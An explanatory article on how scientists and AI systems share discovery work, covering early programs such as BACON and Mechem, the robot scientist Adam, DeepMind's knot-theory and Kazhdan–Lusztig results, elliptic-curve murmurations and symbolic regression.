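# How scientists and specialised AI discover relationships together

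## What does it mean for scientists and an AI to discover something together?

In scientific discovery with artificial intelligence (AI), people and computer programs share the work of finding out something new. The people are usually domain experts, who have deep knowledge of a field, such as chemists or number theorists. They are often looking for a relationship, which is a regular connection between quantities or objects that someone can state and test. For example, the pressure of a gas in a closed container rises with its temperature. A theorem that links two properties of a knot also describes a relationship. Computers have taken part in such searches since the 1960s, and people have argued for about as long over whether a program can really discover anything. Much of that argument comes from treating discovery as a single act.

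### The parts of a discovery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that philosophers have used "discovery" to mean anything from a flash of insight to an entire successful inquiry. In 1840, William Whewell identified three elements of discovery: having a "happy thought", binding the known facts together under it, and verifying the result. Most later philosophers used the word more narrowly. They separated the "context of discovery", in which someone has an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people test it, and many held that only justification follows rules.

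When scientists share the work with a machine, it helps to add one part to each end of Whewell's list. Somebody has to choose a question before anyone can look for a pattern, and a finding that has passed every test may still lack an explanation. Discovery then has five parts: choosing the question, finding a pattern, stating it, justifying it and understanding it.

A baker wants to know why her loaves sometimes collapse, so she has chosen the question. Her nephew, who knows nothing about bread but is good with spreadsheets, goes through a year of her notes and sees that the bad days were mostly warm ones. Together they state the rule that when the kitchen is above 26 degrees, dough that rises for the usual two hours collapses. To justify it, they split a batch on a warm morning, leave half in the cool cellar, and bake both halves. The baker explains that yeast works faster in the warmth,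 so the dough has risen too far before it reaches the oven. She could explain the pattern at once, but had missed it for a year until her nephew, who could not have explained it, found it in her notes. A program could have done the nephew's part, with everything else unchanged.

Scientists divided discoveries in this way long before they had computers. The historian Thomas Kuhn used the example of oxygen, which a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* retells. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas by heating solids, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier supplied the theory of combustion in 1777, but in that theory oxygen was still a "principle of acidity" and not an element. Kuhn concluded that we can rarely say exactly when a discovery happened or even who made it. Whether an AI system "made"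 a discovery may be no easier to answer than whether Priestley did, but there is usually a record of which parts of the work the system carried out.

### Three senses of "beyond human reach"

Experts bring in a machine when some part of the work is out of their own reach, and that phrase has several meanings.

There may be too many cases for anyone to inspect, even though each one is easy. Raul Valdes-Perez, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who built discovery programs in the 1990s, described many discovery tasks in *Discovery Tools For Science Apps* (1999) as searches in a "combinatorial space", where every step offers several choices and the choices multiply. Ten options at each of eight steps make a hundred million candidates. People use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose the promising parts of the space and leave the rest unexamined. A program that searches the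 whole space will therefore often find alternatives to a solution that everyone had thought was the only one.

There may also be too many variables to hold in mind. Even a single case is then hard to understand, because the outcome depends on several quantities at once. If the baker's notes cover twenty conditions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that might act together, but a chart on paper shows only two or three conditions at a time. Biologists face this difficulty with every cell. Stephen Oliver, a Cambridge biologist, predicted in an announcement by the University of Cambridge (2009) that the complexity of living systems would make it "increasingly difficult for scientists to formulate hypotheses unaided".

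The relationship may also be visible only in a representation, or way of writing a problem down, that people do not use. Multiplying 48 by 27 is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, though the numbers are the same. More time and faster machines help when there are too many cases, and statistics helps when there are too many variables, but somebody has to learn or translate an unfamiliar representation. Translation matters a good deal in science. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes scientific discovery from data mining by whether the results appear in a notation the field already uses, such as differential equations in physics or reaction pathways in chemistry.

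### Programs that searched for laws and concepts

The early discovery programs were based on the idea that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to harder problems. Herbert Simon and Pat Langley held this view, as *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts. If they were right, a program that searched with heuristics, much as a person works at a puzzle, should be able to repeat famous discoveries.

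Langley's program BACON, from the 1970s, did this for numerical laws by combining variables algebraically until it found a combination whose value stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. These two rules were enough for a good deal of physics. Kepler's third law is a short example. Let *D* be a planet's distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years.

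| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program forms the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. This new term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

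BACON needed few steps to reach a law because people had already narrowed the problem. It could not determine which data were relevant, which of them to relate, or what form of law to look for, a limit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. BACON found and stated a pattern, and its users did the other parts of the discovery. Symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits data without fixing the formula's form in advance, continues this line of work today.

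*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, a program that searched for concepts instead of formulas. AM started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 heuristics. The heuristics proposed small tasks, such as generalising a concept that had proved useful, and AM worked through the tasks in order of priority. Within an hour it had rebuilt hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and had arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. It then stopped making progress because it could not produce good new heuristics for the areas it had opened up.

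Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to treat heuristics as another subject for discovery. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including the design of naval fleets and of three-dimensional microchips. But learning heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed the difficulty to representation. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and in elementary mathematics a small change to such a program often gives another meaningful concept, whereas a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. Lenat and Brown also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts "really resides", a fair question because a mathematician had to recognise the program's output as numbers.

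### Programs as partners

BACON and AM mostly rediscovered what people already knew. Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, distinguished programs that model how scientists think from programs that take part in current science. The second kind need not work the way a person does, and may use methods no person could, such as enormous searches. By the 1990s, several such programs had contributed to results published in ordinary scientific journals.

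Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It tested each conjecture against a file of varied graphs, dropped those that an existing conjecture seemed to imply, and emailed the rest to mathematicians. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Another program, Arrowsmith, looked for unnoticed links in the medical literature. If one group of articles connects A with B, another connects B with C, and almost nobody cites both groups, there may be an unnoticed link between A and C. Don Swanson used this reasoning to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine, and by 1999 more than twelve laboratories had reported supporting evidence.

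Users interacted most closely with Valdes-Perez's own program, Mechem. A chemist enters the substances that go into a reaction and those that come out, and Mechem lists the simplest series of steps that could lead from one to the other. If the chemist objects to something on the list, he or she enters the objection as a constraint (the program accepts more than a hundred kinds) and runs the search again, repeating this until no objections remain. For one reaction with a palladium and copper catalyst, Mechem generated 41 hypotheses, which chemists then tested in the laboratory.

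Critics had often held this kind of human help against discovery programs. Valdes-Perez replied that nobody thinks less of a scientific author for having co-authors. Langley came to the same view in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998). The paper identifies five steps at which developers or users can influence a program, recommends that they do so, and gives seven published discoveries as evidence.

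In *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, Valdes-Perez (1995) examined discoveries from his own collaborations in biology, chemistry and physics to explain why they had succeeded. He found that each involved a new representation of the task, so the program searched a space unlike any that people had searched for that task before. The parts of the representation could be old and come from elsewhere in science or computing. Mechem, for example, generated reaction steps from basic principles instead of drawing on a catalogue of familiar reactions, so it could find mechanisms that a catalogue would have left out. This explanation differed from the view behind the expert systems of the 1980s, that a program succeeds because it contains a specialist's knowledge. Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, makes the stronger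 claim that with the right representation, discovery "becomes nearly effortless".

This is weak evidence, because a handful of successes, chosen and analysed by someone who took part in them, cannot show what separates success from failure. AM does lend the idea some support that includes failures, since it made progress where its representation suited the subject and stalled where it did not.

### The robot scientist Adam

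People ran the experiments for all these programs, but Adam, a laboratory robot that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University built with colleagues in Cambridge, ran its own. It studied baker's yeast, particularly "orphan" enzymes, which are proteins known to drive a reaction in the yeast but whose genes haven't been identified.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the cycle Adam followed. Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each orphan enzyme, it looked up the genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. To test it, the software used the model to predict that adding a certain nutrient should change how a yeast strain lacking that gene grows. Robot arms prepared cultures for up to a thousand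 experiments a day, and instruments tracked their growth. Statistical software compared the growth curves with those of normal yeast and confirmed or rejected the hypothesis.

Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes in this way and confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence. The researchers checked three of Adam's conclusions by hand, and all three held. The literature already contained evidence for six of the 20, but Adam's database did not include it. One conclusion was wrong. Deleting a gene had altered growth as predicted, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the result equally well. People found this mistake using knowledge of yeast that was not in Adam's model. The model could not represent this kind of regulation, so more cycles would not have exposed the mistake.

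The Cambridge announcement described Adam as the first machine to independently discover new scientific knowledge, which is a fair description of the cycle of hypothesis and test. But King's group chose the question. Oliver and a colleague helped build the model, designed the basic form of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had overlooked the genes.

### Systems that learn from examples

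People wrote most of the rules in BACON, Mechem and Adam by hand. In 1999 Valdes-Perez still thought heuristic search was a better model for discovery than neural networks, because networks match new cases to past experience and nobody has experience at the frontier of knowledge. That judgement is now out of date, because a network doesn't need an expert to imitate if experiments can supply it with examples.

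A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. It takes in numbers that describe a case, which for the baker are temperature, humidity and rising time. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, such as the chance that a loaf will collapse. In supervised learning, the examples come with their correct answers, such as a year of baking days marked "rose" or "collapsed". A training procedure compares each prediction with the answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

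A network with enough weights can score perfectly on its examples without finding a useful rule. It may in effect memorise that loaves collapsed on 3 June and 19 July, which fits the notes exactly but doesn't help predict what will happen tomorrow. This is overfitting, in which the model learns the chance details of its examples instead of the regularity behind them. The standard precaution is to keep some cases out of the search and use them as a test; these are called held-out data. The nephew could set aside every fourth week of the notes and try his rule on those weeks at the end. If he keeps checking those weeks and adjusting the rule to fit them, they no longer provide an independent test.

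A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. No one has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the answers. Further training makes the model follow instructions and write computer code. Such a model is general-purpose, so people can use it for many subjects without rebuilding it. A specialised AI is built or trained for one kind of scientific task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its second generation, from 2021, was much more accurate than the first. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) places the turning point at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Until then, scientists used largely specialised AI.

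An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. Adam followed a cycle its builders had set, whereas current research agents can take a goal in ordinary language and break it into steps. These categories overlap, as Jedlička says of his own typology, and a general-purpose agent can run a specialised system as one of its tools.

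Learning from examples also changes who chooses the representation. Valdes-Perez designed Mechem to express its hypotheses as chemical steps, which any chemist could read. In a neural network, the representation is a by-product of training, spread over thousands or billions of weights. The network may predict a property very well, and so contain a relationship that nobody has yet put into words.

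## How does a trained model show experts where a hidden relationship lies?

If a network can predict one property of an object from its other properties in cases it wasn't trained on, those properties are probably connected. Experts can then examine the network for hints about what the connection is. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues turned this idea into a method and used it to reach new results in two fields of pure mathematics. The team included machine-learning researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney.

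### The method on a familiar formula

The method starts when an expert suspects that one set of quantities, X, determines another, Y. Davies and colleagues illustrate it with Euler's formula, which connects the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a convex solid (one without dents or holes). Suppose nobody knew the formula, and an expert suspected that a solid's number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area (X) determine its number of faces (Y).

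She has a computer list many solids, with the four inputs and the number of faces for each. For a cube with sides of length 2, the inputs are 8 corners, 12 edges, volume 8 and surface area 24, and the correct output is 6. She trains a network on most of the list and tests it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, she has learned little, because there may still be a pattern that is too complicated for that network. If it clearly beats chance, the inputs are probably related to the number of faces.

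She then uses attribution, which measures how much each input contributes to a trained model's prediction. There are several ways to do this. One can remove an input and see how much accuracy drops, or add inputs one at a time. Davies and colleagues used gradient saliency, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In calculus terms, it is the derivative of the output with respect to that input. If the network has learned Euler's formula, the derivative is −1 for corners, +1 for edges, and 0 for both volume and surface area. The expert can forget about volume and surface area and look for a rule that uses only the other two inputs. She soon arrives at

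faces = edges − corners + 2,

which gives 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 for the cube.

Her first conjecture may be wrong. Suppose her list contained only solids with three edges at every corner, such as cubes and tetrahedra. For all of these, the number of faces is also half the number of corners plus 2, so a network could predict it perfectly from the corners alone, and she might conjecture that simpler rule. Looking for counterexamples, she tries a pyramid with a square base. It has 5 corners and 5 faces, but the rule gives 4.5 faces. She adds pyramids to the data and trains the network again, and this time its predictions also depend on the number of edges.

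The expert may go through these steps several times, changing the data, the inputs or the question. Davies and colleagues warn that the network's results hold only for the kind of examples in the data. Many rules may fit the data, so the expert also chooses which conjectures to pursue, and she can prefer one that looks interesting and that she has some idea how to prove.

### The slope of a knot

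In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if someone could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the string moves. Some invariants are geometric, such as lengths and volumes measured in the natural "hyperbolic" geometry of the space around most knots. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and the mathematicians on the team suspected an undiscovered connection between them.

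The team chose about a dozen geometric invariants as inputs and the signature as the output. The signature is easy to compute even for large knots, and because it is a whole number, the network only had to predict one of a limited set of values. The team used SnapPy, a conventional program for knot geometry, to help build a dataset of about 2.7 million knots. About 1.7 million came from a census of knots with up to 16 crossings, and the rest were random diagrams with 80 crossings.

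The team then trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each. On held-out knots, it predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and was never wrong by more than 2. This gave the mathematicians good reason to think a relationship existed.

To find out which inputs mattered, the team gave each input *i* a score:

*r*ᵢ = (1/|𝒳|) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Here *L* is the network's error on a knot, *x*ᵢ is the value of the input, and the sum runs over all knots in the dataset 𝒳. The score therefore measures how much the error changes, on average, when that input changes slightly. It leaves out the direction of the effect, so in Euler's formula corners and edges would score about the same even though one is subtracted and the other added.

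Three inputs stood out, and a new network that used only those three was just as accurate. They describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. If you cut this surface open and lay it flat, you get a parallelogram. One side, μ, corresponds to a loop around the tube, and the other, λ, to a trip along the whole knot. Mathematicians write each side as a complex number, which records both a length and a direction. The three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

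The mathematicians did the next part themselves. They combined the three numbers into a single new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part. The slope has a geometric meaning. Suppose you start on the loop μ, set off at right angles to it, and walk straight ahead until you meet the loop again. Your path is equivalent to one trip along λ minus some number of trips around μ. That number, which need not be whole, is the slope.

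If μ = 1 + *i* and λ = 8, for example, then λ/μ = 4 − 4*i*, and the slope is 4. The team plotted the slope against the signature and saw a clear straight-line trend. The signature was about half the slope, so a knot with slope 4 should have a signature of about 2. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the original network with all its inputs.

The mathematicians then conjectured how far twice the signature, σ(*K*), could be from the slope. They proposed that there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

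|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂,

where vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. The mathematicians nevertheless tried to break it, and generated about 36,000 special knots by repeating a pattern of twists in four, five or six strands and joining the ends. Some of these knots were counterexamples.

To repair the conjecture, the mathematicians brought in the injectivity radius, inj(*K*), which roughly measures how tightly the space around the knot closes up on itself. It was one of the next most important inputs according to the attribution scores. They then proved that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

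|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³.

The last factor loosens the bound for the unusual knots. It equals 8 when the injectivity radius is 0.5, and 1,000 when the radius is 0.1. The radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so the bound is usually informative. The datasets show that *c* must be at least 0.234, and Davies and colleagues think it may be no more than 0.3.

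### A conjecture about permutations

In the team's other project, the input was much harder for a person to take in. A single example could be a graph with 362,880 points.

Each point in these graphs is a permutation, an ordering of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Starting from 1234, you can repeatedly swap two numbers so that the larger one comes first. For example, swapping 1 and 3 gives 3214, and then swapping 2 and 4 gives 3412. If you draw a point for every permutation on any such route from 1234 to 3412, and an arrow for every swap, you get a graph called a Bruhat interval.

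Each pair of permutations connected in this way also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which for 1234 and 3412 is 1 + *q*. David Kazhdan and George Lusztig discovered these polynomials in 1979 while studying symmetry, and they have since appeared in several other parts of mathematics. They are defined by a complicated recurrence that uses the permutations themselves. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which is that the shape of the Bruhat interval's graph would still determine the polynomial if you erased every label. The conjecture does not specify how to get the polynomial from the graph, which makes it a natural subject for this method.

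The team designed a network whose structure resembled the known calculations on labelled intervals, then trained it on unlabelled intervals from a dataset of about 24,000. In his review of the work, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis reports that the network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the interval to the network. The accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99% when they used a part of the graph that earlier mathematical research had suggested. As in Valdes-Perez's programs, the results depended heavily on the representation, which in this case people chose.

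The team next used attribution to find the 1% of points that mattered most to the predictions, and checked which swaps connected them. Extremal reflections (swaps that involve one of the two ends of the range) were more common than expected, and swaps of neighbours were less common. The mathematicians had not anticipated this, and the network had never received labels distinguishing the kinds of swap. The pattern reappeared in ten retrainings.

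While trying to explain it, the mathematicians discovered that every interval splits into two simpler parts. One is a hypercube, which is like the corners and edges of a cube but in any number of dimensions. The other has the shape of an interval between shorter permutations. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) presents a new formula that uses these two parts to compute the polynomial.

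The formula did not settle the conjecture, because you need the labels to find the extremal reflections along which to split the interval. But an unlabelled interval can contain other hypercubes that split it in a similar way, and the team conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for all of them. It did so for about three million intervals and more than 130,000 larger ones. If it always does, you can compute the polynomial without labels.

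### The conjecture since 2021

The new approach drew other mathematicians to the problem. In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024), Barkley and Gaetz proved the hypercube conjecture for intervals that start from the permutation with every number in its original place. With Thomas Lam, they then proved part of the invariance conjecture itself. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) shows that the unlabelled interval determines one coefficient of the polynomial, the number in front of *q*.

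According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, excitement over the DeepMind work encouraged research on the problem, but the proof for the coefficient of *q* extends ideas from Dyer and Leonardo Patimo. The network's hint therefore contributed to this result mainly by attracting people to the problem.

A general-purpose approach then went beyond the partial results and proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing a broad range of results from an unreleased internal model. The proof is number 168 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). It comes with a verification in Lean, a proof checker, as Goertzen, Lacabanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Webs and exponentially large mu-coefficients*. The average result in the release took about as much computing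 as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The theorem leaves some questions open. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) work on a stronger, still unsettled conjecture, which breaks each interval into smaller families of paths and makes a similar claim about each family. Libedinsky (2026) points out in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* that nobody knows how to define the polynomials directly from the interval. Knowing that the graph determines the polynomial does not by itself provide a way to derive the polynomial from the graph. The hypercube conjecture is still interesting because it proposes a way to do this for permutations.

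### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

Newspapers and magazines reported the 2021 results as theorems that an AI had suggested or even proved. Davis replied that it had done neither. He divided the knot project into eleven steps and counted only two as uses of machine learning: finding that the trained network could predict the signature, and working out which inputs mattered. He also thought a neural network was a strange choice, because there were millions of examples but only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and the relationship turned out to be simple. In his view, conventional statistics or an older machine-learning method, such as a support vector machine, would have been more suitable.

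This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but the formula for the slope gives a way to test it. If μ = *a* + *bi*, the slope is λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²). With λ = 8 and *b* = 1, the slope is 0 when *a* is 0, rises to 4 when *a* is 1, and falls to 2.4 when *a* is 3. Fitting a straight line to the original inputs, the simplest kind of statistics, could easily have missed much of this rise and fall. A straight line worked well only after the mathematicians had invented the slope. But a support vector machine can follow curves, and with so many examples it would probably have found the connection. Davis therefore seems right that the knot project did not need a neural network, though it did need some flexible model and a way to rank the inputs.

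He has a different complaint about the work on permutations, where the inputs were enormous graphs and the relationship was complicated. The experts' knowledge, he says, went into almost every stage, from designing the network to interpreting its results. He also asks how many ways of presenting the interval the researchers tried, and how many of them worked. Davies and colleagues do not say, so it is hard to judge how much fruitless work the network saved them.

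Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". Understanding something intuitively means having a sense of why it is true, and no teacher would try to give students that sense by telling them that a pattern holds in 78% of cases and depends mostly on three features. He thinks the network mainly showed which conjectures were probably false and which were worth studying.

That description fits the knot project well. The network narrowed a dozen candidates to three, and the mathematicians worked out the rest from their knowledge of geometry. It fits the other project less well, because nobody had a conjecture about extremal reflections for the network to test. The mathematicians found something unexpected in the attribution results and discovered the new structure by trying to explain it. The network's help there went beyond sorting conjectures, though "intuition" may be the wrong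 word for it.

Davis warned, too, that AI has a history of impressive successes that nobody could repeat on another problem.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

A discovery in number theory the following year used different techniques, but it suggests that the general idea was not a one-off. It concerned elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x* + 1. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Ranks are hard to compute, but it is easy to count a curve's solutions when only remainders after division by a prime *p* matter. For each *p*, mathematicians record a number *a*ₚ, which for most primes is *p* minus this count. The curve above has 7 solutions for *p* = 5, so *a*₅ = −2.

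Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had found that simple classifiers could often tell a curve's rank from a list of its *a*ₚ values. Number theorists already expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions on average, so some connection was unsurprising. But the classifiers did so well that the researchers wanted to know what information they were using. Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, took large groups of curves with the same rank and similar conductors (a conductor is a number that measures a curve's complexity), averaged *a*ₚ over each group, and plotted the averages against *p*.

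The averages formed waves, and the wave for curves of rank 0 tended to be high where the wave for rank 1 was low. The four researchers called the waves "murmurations", after the shifting patterns of starling flocks in flight. An ordinary average was enough to show the pattern, so anyone with a database of elliptic curves could have plotted it years earlier, but nobody had a reason to until the classifiers provided one.

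Proofs followed for related cases. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for murmurations in a family of modular forms, which are functions closely connected to elliptic curves. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland derived a formula for elliptic curves, but they grouped the curves by the size of the coefficients in their equations instead of by conductor.

### Does it help to look inside the model?

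None of these stories shows how much the researchers gained from examining their models, because no second team worked on the same problem without doing so. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) made a small comparison of this kind, with AI agents in place of the mathematicians. In their system, a language-model agent chooses something to predict, generates the data, trains a small model, examines it, states a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. It can also attempt a proof at any point.

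The researchers trained a model on a problem about permutations and gave its predictions to two agents. Each agent had to write a mathematical rule for choosing which two numbers to swap. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers replaced the output of one part of the model on one example with that part's output on another. On 249 new pairs of examples, the rule from the agent that saw only predictions was right for both examples in 174 pairs (70%). The other agent's rule was right for both in 214 pairs (86%).

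This suggests that looking inside a model can help even when its predictions are already informative. But this is only one comparison on one problem, and other parts of the same project were less encouraging. Some patterns the agents found inside models were already known, and others were too messy to turn into a conjecture. In one test, features extracted with a standard interpretability technique were no more useful for prediction than random combinations of the model's internal numbers.

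The agents also got stuck in a way that a mathematician might have noticed sooner. On one problem, an agent kept finding examples that defeated a certain test, first in five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers had to tell it to look for a construction that would work in any number of dimensions. It then found one and proved that it worked.

### What the method needs

This method needs many examples. Davies and colleagues had millions of knots because a computer can generate knots and calculate their invariants easily and almost without error. Getting enough examples is much harder for a scientist who needs a new experiment for each one. The pattern must also appear in cases small enough to compute. If it appeared only in knots with thousands of crossings, it would have been missing from the network's training data.

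The inputs have to contain the relationship in a form the model can learn. If the mathematicians had left λ off their list, no attribution technique could have identified it. The first network for permutations was much less accurate than the later ones, so a poor result may come from how people presented the problem, even when a relationship exists.

The examples also need to be varied, and someone has to look for unusual ones. Millions of ordinary knots supported the first conjecture about the slope, but it failed on knots that people had built to disprove it, which a larger random sample might never have included.

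Attribution only ranks the inputs. It pointed the mathematicians to λ and μ, but they had to think of dividing one by the other.

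## How is a pattern turned into a statement that people can read?

The network in the knot project needed more than 180,000 weights to predict a knot's signature. The mathematicians' slope, Re(λ/μ), predicts it correctly just as often and can be written on one line. Only the slope is a stated relationship, which someone can calculate for a particular knot, interpret, test by looking for knots that break it, and try to prove. People also need a statement to apply a finding to new situations because, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they can only generalise things they understand.

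The mathematicians got from the network to the slope by thinking about geometry. Researchers can also make that step more systematically by searching for a formula directly, building a model from parts that already have a meaning, asking people to name what a model responds to, or using a model to find faults in an existing theory.

### Searching for a formula

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of a formula, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the numbers that make it fit the data best. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well.

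Most programs store each formula as a tree. In the tree for *a*² + 3, the plus sign is at the top. One branch ends in the number 3. The other leads to a power, which has two branches of its own, *a* and 2. The program starts with a set of random formulas, adjusts the numbers in each to fit the data, and measures the remaining error. It keeps the better formulas and makes new ones from them in two ways. Mutation changes one part at random, so *a*² + 3 might become *a*² − 3. Recombination swaps branches between two formulas. If *a*² + 3 and 5 × √*a* swap the branches 3 and √*a*, the results are *a*² + √*a* and 5 × 3. The second is useless because it no longer contains *a*, and the program soon drops it. After thousands of rounds, the surviving formulas usually fit the data much better than the first ones.

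BACON recovered Kepler's third law from data on the planets, and a few of them are enough for a small example. Let *a* be a planet's distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and *T* its period in years. Suppose the program has data only for Mars and Jupiter, and the user holds back Mercury as a test.

| Formula | Parts in the tree | Mars | Jupiter | Mercury (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
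| Observed period | | 1.881 | 11.86 | 0.241 |
| *T* = *a* | 1 | 1.524 | 5.20 | 0.387 |
| *T* = *a*² | 3 | 2.323 | 27.07 | 0.150 |
| *T* = *a*¹·⁵ | 3 | 1.881 | 11.87 | 0.241 |
| *T* = 2.7124*a* − 2.2527 | 5 | 1.881 | 11.86 | −1.203 |

The formulas *T* = *a*² and *T* = *a*¹·⁵ are equally long, so they differ only in their error. The square makes Mars's year 23% too long and Jupiter's more than twice too long, while the power 1.5, which is Kepler's law, is right to within 0.1% for both. The straight line in the last row fits Mars and Jupiter even better than Kepler's law does, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points, but it gives Mercury a year of negative length.

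A program that minimized only the error would choose the line. Symbolic regression programs therefore also consider length. Some add a penalty for every part of the tree. Others keep the most accurate formula of each length and let the user choose, usually at the point where extra parts stop reducing the error much. Here the average error falls from 38% with one part to less than 0.1% with three, which leaves little for two more parts to remove.

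Preferring short formulas helps, but infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of data, and the correct one isn't necessarily the shortest. Data from more planets would rule out the straight line, but some alternatives would always fit too.

The expert also shapes the result before the search begins, by choosing the operators, units and variables. If she allows only addition and multiplication, the program cannot produce *a*¹·⁵, but if she allows every operator, there may be too many formulas to search. If she measures distance in kilometres and time in days, the law includes a constant of about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the program also has to find. She can also tell the program never to add a distance to a time, which rules out many meaningless formulas.

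Choosing the variables may be the hardest step. The full law is *T* = *a*¹·⁵/√*M*, where *M* is the mass of the star compared with the Sun's. A planet at the same distance from a star four times as heavy completes its orbit in half the time. No search of data from our solar system could discover this, because *M* is 1 in every row. Someone has to suspect that the star's mass matters and add data on planets that orbit other stars.

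### From Eureqa to PySR

Symbolic regression reached many scientists through Eureqa, a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson developed at Cornell University. They released it for free in 2009, and more than 80,000 people downloaded it, using it on subjects from cattle herding to the stock market. A software company bought Eureqa in 2017 and merged it into its paid products.

In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published AI Feynman, which combined equation search with a neural network. The program first trains a network on the data, then uses it to test whether the unknown formula splits into simpler pieces. For example, if changing *x* has the same effect whatever the value of *y*, the formula is the sum of a part that depends on *x* and a part that depends on *y*, so the program can look for each part separately. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a set from Richard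 Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for Eureqa.

PySR, an open-source program that Miles Cranmer described in 2023, went back to evolutionary search. Researchers now use it on its own and as a component of newer systems. SRBench, a shared set of tests, compared 14 competing methods in 2021, and Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled that number in *Call for Action* (2025). Methods that succeed on textbook equations don't reliably succeed on research problems. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a comparison of 12 methods on 28 data sets from cosmology and particle astrophysics, in which most did poorly.

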